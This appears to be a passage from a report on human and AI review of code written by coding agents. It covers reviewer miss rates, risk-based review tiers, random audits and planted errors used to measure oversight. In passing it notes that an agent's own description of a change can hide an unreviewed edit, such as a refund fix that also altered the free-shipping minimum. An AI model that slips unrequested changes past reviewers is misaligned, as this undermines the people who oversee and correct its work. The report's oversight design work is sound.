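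General questions won't help a reviewer who doesn't know the rule that the code breaks. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of several short functions. Claude found all the textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run. Detection of bugs that required knowledge of a particular field ranged from 0% to 100%, even across four models from three developers. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five runs of one test, the reviewer missed this bug, objected to an assumption about sorting, and declared the implementation correct.

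Adding an AI reviewer therefore helps most if it misses different errors than human reviewers do. In the earlier example, 12 of the 200 changes were wrong and human reviewers caught six. Suppose an AI reviewer catches eight of the 12. If its misses are unrelated to theirs, about two errors remain. If it catches the same six and only two others, four remain.

### Whether people should keep reading every diff

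*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents should replace human inspection. A person reads a diff, while an agent can also consult the full file, the tests and the history of each function, and can repair a fault and rerun the tests. It also works equally carefully at any hour. The experiments support part of this argument, since people missed nearly half of the wrong answers even when their only task was to look for errors. An AI review can also be quick and cheap. In the security test, Claude Opus 5.5 took an estimated 1.4 minutes and cost an estimated $0.44.

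Developers say it is hard to keep up with agents' work. One developer quoted in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) has a "very surface level" understanding of the code because they didn't create it. Hiring more reviewers would not solve this, because the code would be unfamiliar to them too. Other developers feel they have to review everything again after each correction, because the agent may have changed something else as well.

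The argument for human review is that someone has to know the right result. A second model with the same documents might agree with the agent that counted the returns period from shipping, but a person who deals with customers would know that it starts at delivery. Even the best AI reviewer in CRBugBench missed about a fifth of the bugs that people had caught before the merge. If developers stop reading code, they may lose the knowledge that lets them catch such bugs. In the *Hedwig* survey, 12 of the 21 users worried about losing their understanding of their own code.

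Both arguments are good, but they support different kinds of check. A test that someone writes from the shop's policy, such as one that returns two coats and requires an $80 refund, is an independent check, unlike a second model's opinion. Writing the test requires human judgment only once, and the test can then run on every change with almost no extra work.

When people can specify a result like this, it makes sense for them to spend less time reading diffs and more time writing and approving tests. Human review of diffs should remain the main safeguard where nobody can write a good test or where a mistake would be hard to undo. But it can't be the main safeguard for every change at a company where the number of changes triples while the number of reviewers grows by half.

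### Deciding what to review

The value of reviewing a change depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how likely the reviewer is to notice, and how much harm that would prevent. Suppose 6% of changes are wrong and a reviewer catches half of them. If a faulty refund calculation would cost $10,000, reviewing it saves 0.06 × 0.5 × $10,000, or $300 on average. If a mistake on a help page would cost $20, reviewing it saves 60 cents, far less than the reviewer's time. A shop might therefore set rules like these:

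| Change | Can the shop undo a mistake? | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Wording on a help page | Yes, in minutes | Automatic checks and occasional audits |
| Layout of an internal report | Yes, but someone may have used the report | AI review, with a person for any unresolved warning |
| Refund calculation | Only partly, once money has gone out | A person reads the diff and tries a real case |
| Deletion of customer records | Only from a backup | A person approves a preview and confirms that the backup works |

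Ordinary software should assign the category from the files and data that a change affects. If it relied on the agent's description, the earlier refund fix could have changed the free-shipping minimum without anyone reviewing that change. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) let AI reviewers mark a patch "uncertain" instead of accepting or rejecting it, and a company could send those patches to a person. The paper also found that larger models weren't consistently better reviewers, so a company should test an AI reviewer on the company's past bugs before relying on it.

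Limiting the size of each change makes the remaining reviews easier. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and reviewers also had more pull requests to read. When an agent corrects its work, the software can show what has changed since the reviewer last looked. A reviewer who has already read 300 lines then has to check only the six that the agent altered, and can see whether any of them are unrelated to the correction.

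### Audits and planted errors

A company that lets some changes through without human review needs another way to find out how many are wrong. It can have someone thoroughly examine a random sample of merged changes, with enough time to run the software. The sample has to include changes that nobody questioned, because silent errors remain in those.

In the earlier example, reviewers catch six of the 12 wrong changes, which leaves six among the 194 merged ones. An audit of 20 merged changes would miss all six about half the time. If the company audits 20 from every such batch, it will have examined 200 changes after ten batches and will typically have found about six errors. That suggests an error rate of 3%, although the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. This estimate is precise enough to reveal a serious problem, but not a small change from one month to the next.

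To measure how attentive reviewers are, a company can plant errors whose location it knows. If reviewers catch ten of 20 planted errors, they probably catch about half of similar real ones. The same rate gives an estimate of how many real errors they missed:

real errors in total ≈ real errors caught / share of planted errors caught

If reviewers also caught six real errors, the estimated total is 6/0.5 = 12, so about six remain. But with only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could be between about 27% and 73%, so the company has to combine results over several months. It should use them to judge the review process, because there will be far too few planted errors to judge individual reviewers.

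The estimate also depends on planting realistic errors. If the planted errors are easier to catch than the real ones and reviewers find 70% of them, the formula gives 6/0.7, or about 8.6 real errors, and the company will believe that fewer than three remain when six do. Old silent failures are good errors to plant because someone has already missed each of them. The loosened refund test would be better than a misspelled variable, which the software would catch anyway.

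Reviewers should know that the company plants errors, but not where, and the harness must keep planted errors from reaching customers even if a reviewer approves them. The same method works for permission prompts. An occasional request to delete the wrong folder, on a system where the command does nothing, would show how often people refuse bad requests. These tests might also keep people more alert, since participants in the gauge-watching experiments checked the automation more when its reliability varied.
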